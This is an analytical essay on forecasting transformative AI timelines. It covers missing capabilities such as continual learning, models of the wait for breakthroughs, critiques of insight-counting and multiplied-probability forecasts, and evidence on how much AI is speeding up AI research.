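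Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, is a more recent member of this group. He agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train AI on large numbers of chips. He argues that this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". As programming gets cheaper, he expects good ideas to become worth more than good execution.

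Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the field went wrong earlier. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objects to the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. People and animals learn as they act, and a system that learns first and then stops is unusual. Someone who accepts this would not expect an addition to today's models to be enough, because developers build those models with training separate from use.

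The best-known survey on the question comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its presidential panel on the future of AI research asked 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. The panel reported in March 2025 that 76% had answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

That result shows that confidence in scaling was a minority view among these respondents, but not how much the others thought was missing. People who thought one modest idea was missing would have given the same answer as people who agreed with Sutton. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether reasoning models, which were only about six months old when the panel reported, counted as a current approach. The question didn't ask how long any missing ideas would take to find. The respondents were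 mostly academics who answered before AI won its Olympiad gold medal, so the result shouldn't be taken as the view of researchers in late 2026.

### The candidates

Continual learning, which means building up knowledge and skill from experience over time, is the ability that people most often name as missing from AI. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains why this is hard. A neural network spreads each piece of knowledge across many of its weights, the values that training adjusts, so changing them to teach it something new can overwrite what it knew before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. The brain seems to avoid the problem by storing new memories quickly in largely separate groups of cells in the hippocampus, while the neocortex changes slowly.

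Developers therefore train a model in large batches and then keep its weights fixed while people use it. The model can adapt to the text in its context during a session, but the adaptation is lost when the session ends. Some products try to preserve it by condensing earlier work into a summary. Patel found that a coding tool would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked hard on because the summary had left out the reason for it.

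Optimists reply that a new employee may need six months to become useful, and a large enough context could hold six months of experience. Patel doubts this, because the context would keep growing with everything the model experiences, whereas people compress what they learn, which he thinks helps them to generalise. He also considers it wasteful that models learn nothing from serving users, which takes 30 to 50% of a company's compute. Leading figures at Anthropic are more hopeful. According to Transformer, chief executive Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems", and researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In November 2026 Patel still said that models lack the ability to learn, and noted that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem but could not do his video editor's job.

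A closely related issue is data efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example. Patel estimates that models in training are about a millionth as efficient as a person. The usual reply is that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, and that models learn much faster from material in their context than during training.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a stronger argument in a reply to Patel. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. An AI that used data and compute as efficiently as a person does to learn would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt concludes that companies will probably make up for AI's less efficient learning with far more data and compute, and so fully automate AI research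 before AI matches people at learning on the job. On this view, transformative AI does not require human-level data efficiency.

Poor data efficiency also makes it harder for models to carry skills into new areas, because a model that needs thousands of attempts to learn can only learn where it can make that many. Patel's example is computer use, where models have improved much more slowly than at coding, even though a program can easily check whether an AI ordered the right item from a shop. He says this is because developers can make a thousand identical copies of a programming task but cannot send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout. Developers can build replicas of popular websites, and better coding models should make that cheap. But nobody can replicate an election or a new business, where the result arrives months later and each attempt starts under different conditions.

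A model could still do well at those things if skills from checkable tasks carry over, but Patel considers how far they do an open question. AI's results on messy work are less impressive than its results in mathematics. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), an episode recorded in July, covers experiments in which AI agents organise live events, run simulated vending machines, and manage a real café and shop. It lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

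Long-term planning has improved the most. METR measures it by a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes progress that was faster than she expected. In January 2026 the best time horizon was about five hours, and she predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March it was already about twelve hours, although the test had so few long tasks that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

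Since then AI has done much larger jobs. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI converted Bun, a program with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expected AI to reach horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

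Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures badly overstate what AI can do on the job. He relies on internal data from OpenAI and Google, which show much shorter horizons on real work. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts had implied. Greenblatt and Naam can both be right, because Greenblatt's claim covers only tasks that are easy to check. Together they suggest that models can now carry out very long plans when they get clear feedback along the way, but lose much of this ability without it.

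### How Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Patel centred his forecast on continual learning, and later revised the date without withdrawing the argument. In June 2025 he wrote that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and get better with practice, and that users of a language model have no equivalent way to teach it. He argued that no one would learn the saxophone from a teacher who sent each student away at the first mistake and gave the next one written notes about what went wrong, however good the notes were.

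He saw no obvious way to add this kind of learning to existing models. If progress stopped there, he thought, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He also expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, when companies could no longer increase training compute so fast and researchers would have found the easier algorithmic improvements.

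Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies' own training methods suggest that an AI that learns like a person is not close. The companies were paying suppliers to build training environments in which models learned to use a web browser or Excel. He reasoned that this would be pointless if such an AI were close, because it could learn Excel by itself.

By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030 and thought it plausible in 2027. Earlier that year he would have said it was most of a decade away. He still thought that models were worse than people at almost everything and that their poor learning made them less productive, but he had changed his mind about who would solve the learning problem. He argued that if AI could do AI research as well as the best people, it could make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the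 resulting systems would be general in the way people are.

He expected this because of the progress in mathematics. AI has solved famous problems there without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. That is a serious limitation in a field that exists to improve human understanding, but AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better, and they can often measure that. Patel also cites Douglas's view that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to train networks in parallel and connect distant parts of a text. If breakthroughs are often new combinations of known parts, persistent AI systems with very wide knowledge should be good at finding them.

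Critics questioned whether progress towards general intelligence is so easy to measure. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a number that an AI cannot game. Patel replied with examples of measures that don't depend on any particular method, such as the loss on unseen text or how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. These measures would let an AI recognise a better learning algorithm once it had one, but they would be less help in deciding what to try first.

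An *AI 2027* co-author had given Patel much the same answer in June 2025, with even odds that continual learning would arrive by the end of 2028. The co-author expected AI to be doing much of the research by then, so an idea that seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would come within the year. Patel assumed in both of his forecasts that models lack something important. His date is now earlier because he assumes that AI will do much of the work of finding it, rather than people working at their usual pace.

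### From "AI can't do this" to "AI needs a breakthrough"

An ability that models lack calls for a breakthrough only if transformative AI needs the ability and models won't gain it in time through scaling and small refinements. People often conclude from the missing ability alone that a breakthrough is needed.

The first claim has often failed. In 2024 Patel asked Amodei why language models, despite knowing so much, had never made discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. Two years later they were doing so in mathematics. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a large breakthrough that broke the existing trend. In 2026 he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, after models began to complete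 very large software tasks. A forum post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, criticised people who used straight lines on graphs to justify forecasts of AGI before 2030. Its writer later added a note conceding that they seemed to have been wrong.

These reversals are weaker evidence than they seem, because nearly all of them concern mathematics and software, where answers are easy to check. Patel's doubts about computer use held up better, and in 2026 he still described progress there as slow. Closing a gap also doesn't prove that no new idea was needed. Mathematical ability improved rapidly after reasoning models arrived, so a sceptic who said in 2022 that it needed a breakthrough would have been right, but might have expected that breakthrough a decade too late.

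A better test is whether the ability improves as models get larger and training gets longer. Time horizons do so fairly steadily, which suggests that developers can improve long-term planning by spending more on scale. But Transformer reports that catastrophic forgetting is as hard to avoid in modern language models as it was in the tiny networks of the 1980s. Of the candidates, lasting changes to the weights therefore seem most likely to need a new idea. This judgement is based on published methods, and companies may have better ones that they haven't disclosed.

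The second claim is weak even for continual learning. If Greenblatt is right that AI research needs no human-like learner, companies could automate that research first and look for such a learner afterwards. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people very little chance of competing with it. Such a system might never have run a business or a campaign.

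Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling, new paradigms, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI. The routes can run in parallel, so progress on the others need not wait for a new paradigm. A new paradigm would matter most if the other routes slowed down, and Genewein and colleagues think it possible that the current paradigm will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. So far there is little sign of that in AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

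People who disagree about this can still have surprisingly similar forecasts for the next few years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Yet Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Someone who thinks that existing methods might suffice, but that a missing idea could take a long time to find, would naturally make a forecast like Erdil's, with a real chance of very early arrival and a median more than a decade away.

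## How can missing breakthroughs be turned into a date?

A forecast like Erdil's can come from guessing how many major ideas are missing and how often researchers find ideas of that size. Both guesses are hard to make well. Dividing the first by the second gives the time remaining, and at least shows how far a disagreement about either guess moves the date.

### Waiting for one idea, or for two

Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. On any given day the chance of one is tiny. The chance of none in *t* years is the chance of none on the first day, times the chance of none on the next, and so on. Multiplying these many numbers just below 1 gives e^(−λ*t*), so the chance that a breakthrough has arrived by year *t* is

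1 − e^(−λ*t*)

With λ = 0.2, or one breakthrough every five years on average, the chance of a breakthrough is 18% within one year and 63% within five. It reaches 50% after ln(2) / 0.2 ≈ 3.5 years, the median wait. The average wait is longer, at five years, because a few waits are very long. In this model, the time already spent waiting doesn't make a breakthrough more likely, so after ten years without one, the average further wait is still five years.

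Now suppose that transformative AI needs two ideas in sequence, because nobody can start on the second problem before solving the first. At year *t* the world is still waiting if no idea has arrived, or if exactly one has. The chance of exactly one is λ*t* × e^(−λ*t*). The same reasoning for *k* ideas gives

chance that all *k* have arrived by year *t* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*) × [1 + λ*t* + (λ*t*)²/2! + … + (λ*t*)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!]

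This is the Erlang distribution. For *k* = 2 and λ = 0.2, the median is 8.4 years, more than twice the 3.5-year median for a single idea, because medians don't add up the way average waits do. The spread is wide, with a 10% chance that both ideas arrive within 2.7 years and a 10% chance that they take more than 19.

Researchers may be able to work on both problems at once. If two groups each take one problem and make breakthroughs at a rate of λ = 0.2 a year, the chance that both have finished by year *t* is (1 − e^(−λ*t*))², and the median falls from 8.4 years to 6.1. This is entirely because the second group adds effort. If a single group splits its effort between the problems, then moves all of it to whichever is left, the median is still 8.4 years.

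Two ideas can also be substitutes, meaning that either would be enough. In that case the two groups' rates add up to 0.4 a year, and the median wait is only 1.7 years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether continual learning and better data efficiency are both required, or whether solving one would make the other unnecessary.

### The later of two dates

Transformative AI needs both affordable compute and ideas, so it arrives when the later of the two does. Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts describes a similar model for whole brain emulation (simulating an entire human brain on a computer). Emulation needs enough hardware, a project that can pay for it, a detailed brain scan and enough neuroscience to make the scan run. The model repeatedly draws a random date for each of these four requirements and takes the latest. The resulting probability of emulation is 25% by 2050 and 88%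 by 2100.

Drawing the dates separately assumes that they are independent, but better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience too. The same problem arises with ideas and compute. If there is a 70% chance of affordable compute by some year and a 60% chance of the ideas by then, the chance of both is 42% if they are independent, but could be as high as 60% if the same developments bring both about. The chance is probably above 42%, because a good idea can also make training cheaper.

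Forecasters also don't know how many ideas are missing, so they have to average over the possibilities. Suppose that compute becomes affordable in year 3, and that a forecaster gives a 50% chance that no idea is missing, 30% that one is and 20% that two are, in sequence. With λ = 0.2, the chance of transformative AI by year 5 is 74%:

| Missing ideas | Probability | Chance that all have arrived by year 5 | Contribution |
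|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| One | 30% | 63% | 19% |
| Two | 20% | 26% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | | 74% |

In this distribution, the chance of arrival is zero until year 3 and then jumps to 66%, because in half of cases compute is the only obstacle and in some others the missing ideas have already been found. The median is therefore year 3, but the chance does not reach 90% until about year 11. Two forecasters who agree on the cost date and the rate of breakthroughs can still make very different forecasts if they disagree about how many ideas are missing. If the chance that no idea is missing is 20% instead of 50%, with the rest split between one and two missing ideas in the same proportion as before, the chance of arrival by year 5 falls from 74% to 59%. Halving the rate of breakthroughs instead lowers it only to 64%.

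If year 5 passes without transformative AI, the forecaster can rule out that no ideas were missing. Two missing ideas now look more likely than one, by 57% to 43%, although two started out less likely. A long wait is therefore evidence that the problem was harder than it looked.

The example makes strong assumptions. It treats the cost date as certain and unaffected by new ideas, although a breakthrough might cut the compute required. It also assumes that an idea takes effect immediately, although developers usually need time to scale up a new method. The rate λ is also a guess, and uncertainty about it makes long waits more likely. If λ is certainly 0.2, the chance of twenty years without a breakthrough is about 2%. If λ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, which has the same average, the chance is about 7%.

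### When AI joins the search

The rate will not stay constant if AI starts to make breakthroughs itself. The formulas still work when the rate changes if λ*t* is replaced by the total number of breakthroughs expected by year *t*. For two breakthroughs in sequence, the median date is when this total reaches 1.68.

If AI multiplies the rate by five after two years, the median falls from 8.4 years to about 3.3. The first two years contribute 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 expected breakthroughs, and the remaining 1.28 take another 1.28 years at the new rate of one a year. If AI only doubles the rate, the remaining 1.28 take 3.2 years and the median is about 5.2 years.

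In the example with an uncertain number of missing ideas, the chance of arrival by year 5 rises from 74% to 83% if AI doubles the rate at which ideas are found, and to 96% if it multiplies that rate by five. With enough help from AI, the number of missing ideas hardly matters. But this assumes that AI can provide this speedup before the missing ideas are found, and that it speeds up the search for deep ideas as much as the search for small improvements.

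The public evidence for such a multiplier is mixed. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found clear changes in how fast software vulnerabilities and mathematical results are discovered, but no comparable change in public records of algorithmic optimisation. Language models contributed to two of those series of records, one for nanoGPT (a small language model) and one for CIFAR-10 (an image-recognition task). These records mostly measure refinements, so they are weak evidence of how often AI will help produce a breakthrough like the transformer.

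### How often do breakthroughs arrive?

There are too few past breakthroughs to estimate their rate precisely. If the transformer and the reasoning model are the only breakthroughs of their size in the fourteen years since AlexNet, the average is one every seven years, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about one every two years to one every forty. Starting the count in 2017 gives one every four or five years, but this biases the rate upward because the transformer was published that year.

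In January 2025, Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter *Am I Stronger Yet?*, described a slow and a fast path to AGI in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. In his slow scenario, AI needs further breakthroughs on the scale of transformers and reasoning models, and one arrives only every few years. AI makes the researchers looking for them just twice as fast. By 2035, AI has disrupted some industries but has not transformed the world.

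Newman did not state how many breakthroughs are missing, but that scenario implies a number. If "every few years" means every three, with AI's help included, there would be an average of 3.3 breakthroughs in a decade. With three missing, AGI would probably arrive by 2035. The slow outcome becomes more likely only if at least four are missing.

For the fast scenario, Newman counted one major breakthrough in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. He thought AGI needed several more, which should take at least twice as long, so he found it hard to imagine AGI arriving before the end of 2028 without a good deal of luck. He expected that AGI within three or four years would require at least one breakthrough a year on a par with reasoning models. At an average of one a year, the median wait for four breakthroughs in sequence is 3.7 years.

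Ryan Greenblatt gave a much lower estimate in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which he wrote in late 2025. He estimated that massive, trend-breaking breakthroughs in AI occur "more like every 10 years than every couple of years", at least for the automation of software engineering. The table shows how much these differences matter when ideas have to arrive in sequence.

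| Average rate | Median wait for one idea | For two | For three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 0.7 years | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| One every three years | 2.1 years | 5.0 years | 8.0 years |
| One every five years | 3.5 years | 8.4 years | 13.4 years |
| One every ten years | 6.9 years | 16.8 years | 26.7 years |

But Newman counted ideas he thought AGI needed, while Greenblatt counted only ideas big enough to lift progress well above its existing trend. Greenblatt thought that trend already included some substantial advances. Using Greenblatt's ten years in the table as the wait for each missing idea will therefore give dates that are too late, unless every missing idea is big enough to break the trend. Greenblatt thought transformatively powerful AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years.

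### Could one breakthrough have rescued Anthropic's prediction?

Greenblatt needed the rate to assess a specific forecast. In March 2025, Anthropic wrote in a post about its advice to the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. "Powerful AI" meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. The advice itself said only that such systems could emerge that soon. Greenblatt treated the prediction as a probability of about 50%.

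To make the prediction testable, he specified that powerful AI should be able to fully or almost fully automate AI research, scientific research that people can do remotely, and the great majority of remote white-collar jobs. He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously could automate none of these by the start of July 2027.

Greenblatt then worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 by compressing the schedule of the *AI 2027* scenario. On that path, AI would make research engineers about five times as fast by September 2026 and almost completely automate their work by December. The trend in METR's time horizons implied much slower progress, with AI completing 16-hour tasks about half the time at the end of 2026. He put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and thought it would probably require an algorithmic breakthrough.

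His two figures are roughly consistent. At a rate of one breakthrough every ten years, the chance of at least one in the roughly eighteen months that remained was about 14%. But developers need time to collect new data and scale up a new kind of training, so an idea found at the last moment would have been no use. The chance of a breakthrough in the first six months was only about 5%.

Greenblatt also considered whether AI might speed up research enough without a breakthrough. He doubted it, because even if engineers effectively worked ten times as fast, AI progress might be only around 70% faster. METR later found a similar gap at Anthropic between staff productivity and overall progress.

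METR's time horizons ran ahead of that trend in 2026. Greenblatt had said in advance that he would raise his 6% to perhaps 15% if, by June 2026, AI was making research engineers about three times as fast and usually completing tasks that take people several weeks. He would then give a 50% chance of powerful AI by the start of 2031. So even if the year had gone largely as Anthropic expected, he would still have thought its date unlikely.

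### Should more researchers mean more breakthroughs?

All these rates are per calendar year, but far more people work on AI now than in 2012. If each researcher has the same chance of a breakthrough in a year, the rate should grow in proportion to the number of researchers. Suppose the rate starts at 0.2 a year and the number of researchers doubles every five years. The median wait for two ideas in sequence is then 5.6 years, compared with 8.4 if the rate stays constant. If doubling the number of researchers raises the rate by only 41%, because they get in each other's way or the easy ideas run out, the median is 6.6 years.

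Tom Davidson faced the same choice in an earlier report for Open Philanthropy. He asked what probability of AGI would be reasonable for someone who knew only how much effort had gone into AI research since 1956 and that it had not yet produced AGI. His method treats past research as a series of failed trials. Epoch AI notes that a trial could be a calendar year, a month or a year of one researcher's work.

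The forecast can depend heavily on what counts as a trial. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials, after *n* failures, at *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). If each year is a trial, seventy years of failure give a chance of about 7% for the next five years. But if the number of researchers doubles every five years, the next five years will contain about as much work as the field's entire past, and counting researcher-years gives a chance of about 50%. Davidson generalised the rule, partly because Laplace's version gives the first trial an implausibly high 50% chance of success. With his adjustments and a range of definitions of a trial, the chance of AGI was 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

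In a footnote, Greenblatt argues that trend-breaking breakthroughs should become rarer as a field grows. If a field produces four equally important ideas a year on average, its yearly progress typically varies by about half. If it produces 400, the variation is only about 5%, and no single idea makes much difference to the total. He adds that the argument is weaker if a few ideas matter vastly more than the rest.

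Both arguments can be right. A larger field should find a particular missing idea sooner, while fewer of its ideas visibly break the trend. Only the first effect matters for the waiting-time formula, so the rate should probably grow with the number of researchers, though less than proportionally. One online commentator made a rough adjustment of this kind, starting from one breakthrough every ten years, and expected the next one in four to six years instead of eight to twelve because of more researchers and some help from AI.

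### Counting insights since 1945

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, published a forecast based only on technical insights. It listed the major insights in the history of AI and considered compute separately, assuming that more computing power alone would not be enough. According to Epoch AI, the list covered discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, and the group estimated the rate of discovery by fitting a straight line to the data since 1945.

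The user of the model supplies the other input, a guess at the fraction *f* of the necessary insights that researchers have already found. If discovery has followed a straight line from zero in 1945, the 73 years to 2018 produced that fraction, and the rest will take

73 × (1 − *f*) / *f* years

If researchers had found 90% of the insights by 2018, finding the rest would take eight years. If they had found 50%, it would take 73 years, and if they had found 10%, more than 650. This calculation leaves out randomness in the timing, which is reasonable when the list of insights is long, because short and long waits tend to cancel out.

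Users who had no view on *f* could choose a Pareto distribution, which allows that nearly everything remains to be discovered. With this choice, Epoch AI reports a 4% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. The simplified formula comes close to all of these figures if the chance that AI needs more than *x* times the insights already found is *x*^(−0.23). With that exponent, there is a 50% chance that researchers have found less than a twentieth of what they need. The late median therefore comes from the distribution assumed for users with no view on *f*, and the historical data have little influence on it.

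Epoch AI's main concern is the model's assumption that insights accumulate at a constant rate. This is too optimistic if researchers found the easiest insights first, and too pessimistic if a larger field makes discoveries faster. When Epoch AI's staff combined five models, they gave this one a weight of 3% and Cotra's 50%.

Progress since 2018 also counts against this model. If insights had kept accumulating at a constant rate, eight more years would have added only about 11% to their total. In that time AI went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to solving a Millennium Prize problem, as an OpenAI system did in the autumn of 2026. Either insights came much faster, or a few of them achieved far more when combined with enormous amounts of compute. A model that counts insights and leaves out compute can't represent the second possibility.

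### Multiplying ten probabilities

In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer, then a director of AI product at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, listed ten things they thought had to happen for transformative AGI by 2043, estimated a probability for each, and multiplied the probabilities together. To meet their high bar, AI, with robots where necessary, had to do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. Superhuman AI that was too expensive for ordinary use would not count.

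| Event by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier events |
|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| Someone invents a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Someone invents cheap, good robots and scales up production | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
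| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The missing algorithms contribute little to this low total. If two ideas must arrive in sequence, at an average of one every ten years, the chance of having both within twenty years is 59%, almost the same as the 60% in the table. Raising that 60% to 100% would lift the total only from 0.4% to 0.7%. Someone certain of the first three events would still get only about 10% from the other seven.

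Much of the pessimism comes from the 16% for running cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least ten thousand times the speed Cotra assumed for her brain-sized model. A critic replied that AI already matched people on many visual tasks with far less computation than that estimate would suggest. Sanders answered that early AGI would be inefficient but improve quickly, and that their range for it went down to 10¹⁶.

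Multiplying the probabilities in a long list of requirements can produce a small number even when each requirement is likely to be met. Ten events with a probability of 80% each have only an 11% chance of all happening. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged this danger. The usual objection is that the events are correlated. Good AI would attract money for chips, help to design robots and lower running costs, so achieving one of these things would make the others more likely. Multiplying the probabilities as if the events were unrelated would then give too low a result.

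Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for this. However strongly two events are correlated, the chance of both is the chance of the first times the chance of the second *given the first*. When they put chips and power at 46%, for example, they assumed that the world already had the algorithms, the low running costs and the robots. They said the figure would have been much lower without that assumption.

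This answers the objection in principle, but critics found estimates that didn't follow the rule. The 70% for wars relied heavily on the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Taiwan would probably matter less in a world that had greatly expanded chip production. The reply conceded that the estimate might depend too much on where factories are today. Another critic noticed that the chance of a depression came from ordinary historical rates, even though the calculation assumed a world about to automate nearly all work.

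A deeper problem is that many of the requirements can compensate for each other. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and cleverer AI can manage with clumsier robots. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average, which is 50%, by calculating the chance that all five are above average, which is about 3%. Conditional probabilities don't fix this, because the calculation still leaves out every case in which one factor is disappointing and another makes up for it. The critic later accepted that the running-cost estimate allowed for algorithms much more efficient than the brain, but then could not see what the separate 60% for algorithms measured.

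The list also includes five events that could derail progress but none that could put it back on track. A commentator added three: an international race, a scientific breakthrough made by an AGI that is still too expensive for general use, and an economic boom that pours money into the field. Giving each a 5% chance raises the overall probability from 0.4% to about 14%, and giving each only 1% still raises it to about 3%. The commentator admitted that if the world would otherwise miss 2043 by decades, putting progress back on track would be harder than derailing it. The authors agreed that including such events is very reasonable and gives much higher probabilities.

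The forecast is therefore a poor guide to when AI will first be transformative, even if 0.4% were right for the demanding milestone it describes. Sanders said they would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as humans, or for AI that more than doubled the world economy.

Sanders also doubted that AI would speed up its own development much before it was close to that milestone. OpenAI then had about 400 employees. If AI did half the work there, they could do the work of 800, which he did not think would be path-breaking. Millions of capable people were not working on AI because nobody would pay them to, so he thought a shortage of money and computing power held back progress more than a shortage of minds. His most detailed critic expected automated research to shorten the wait radically, and both men thought this was probably their biggest disagreement.

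## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an eleven-week study, carried out that autumn, of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. The progress multiplier that two-stage models need is the part of this speedup that comes from AI.

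Direct evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI progress overall is rare. Most studies measure the speedup on particular kinds of work, and estimating the overall effect from those results takes further assumptions. A controlled trial can show that AI caused a change in speed, but only on tasks small enough to assign at random. Surveys can cover a whole job, provided that people can judge their own speed. Measuring how much code a company writes avoids that problem, though a company can write a lot of code without learning much. AI models' test scores come closest to measuring progress itself, but they can rise faster for reasons unrelated to AI assistance.

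### From trials to surveys

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known trial, choosing at random which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. They nevertheless believed that AI had made them about 20% faster (Kwa, 2026).

The 19% figure is out of date, because the models of early 2025 were far worse at coding than today's. METR ran a second trial and reported in February that the new data suggested newer models do speed developers up materially (METR, 2026). But so many developers now preferred to use AI that METR could no longer recruit a representative group to work without it. Those who still agree are probably the ones who gain least from AI, so a trial of this kind would tend to underestimate the effect. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

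Surveys avoid the recruitment problem, but people can misjudge whether AI helps them at all, as the 2025 trial showed. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold, though METR was sceptical that the gains were that large.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In a company survey in March 2026, the median answer was that AI had quadrupled output. The twelvefold figure from October was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for the Claude Mythos 5 model, according to The Indian Express. It came from informal emoji polls on Slack, a workplace chat program. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains are not the same as company-wide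 gains. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on an internal survey in a report on the risks of its models, citing the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

An honest answer of twelvefold could still mean little, because the speedup depends on which tasks are counted. METR distinguishes the speedup on the tasks people used to do, the speedup on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value. Suppose that AI speeds up only chart plotting, by a factor of 20. A researcher who used to plot for one hour in a ten-hour day could now finish the same work in 9.05 hours, a speedup of about 1.1. But because plotting is now so quick, the researcher does it for five hours a day. By hand, those charts would have taken 100 hours and the whole day's work 105, so the speedup on current tasks is 10.5, compared with 1.1 on the old ones.

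Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how research depends on labour and compute is another reason to discount the survey figures. He suggests that, roughly,

speedup of research = (speedup of researchers)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

If researchers really worked four times as fast with the same compute, research would go about 2.1 times as fast. Yet in April 2026, a month after its survey, Anthropic said that AI's acceleration of research was "well short" of a doubling. If Greenblatt's exponents are about right, the survey answers were too high. The twelvefold figure would imply research was going 3.9 times as fast, about twice what METR later found.

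### What does eight times as much code imply?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the company's internal data to argue that AI is already speeding up AI development. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day as in 2021–2024, where merging means adding finished code to the company's shared software. This figure doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own speed.

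Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much faster research must be going if this is true. His simplest model is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use for any product that needs more than one input:

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1−*β*)

where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of other work stays the same and the amount of code rises by a factor of *M*, output rises by a factor of *M*^*β*. With half their time on coding and eight times as much code, researchers produce √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

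Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code, which is more than we would expect if other work were a strict bottleneck. In that case, even instant coding would only double a researcher's output, so there would be no reason to write more than twice as much code. Kwa concludes that other work cannot be a strict bottleneck, at least if people spend their time sensibly.

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes one particular degree of substitution between code and other work. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general function, in which a number *σ* measures how easily each can replace the other. At *σ* = 0, neither can replace the other, and at high values they are nearly interchangeable.

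| Substitutability (*σ*) | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07 |

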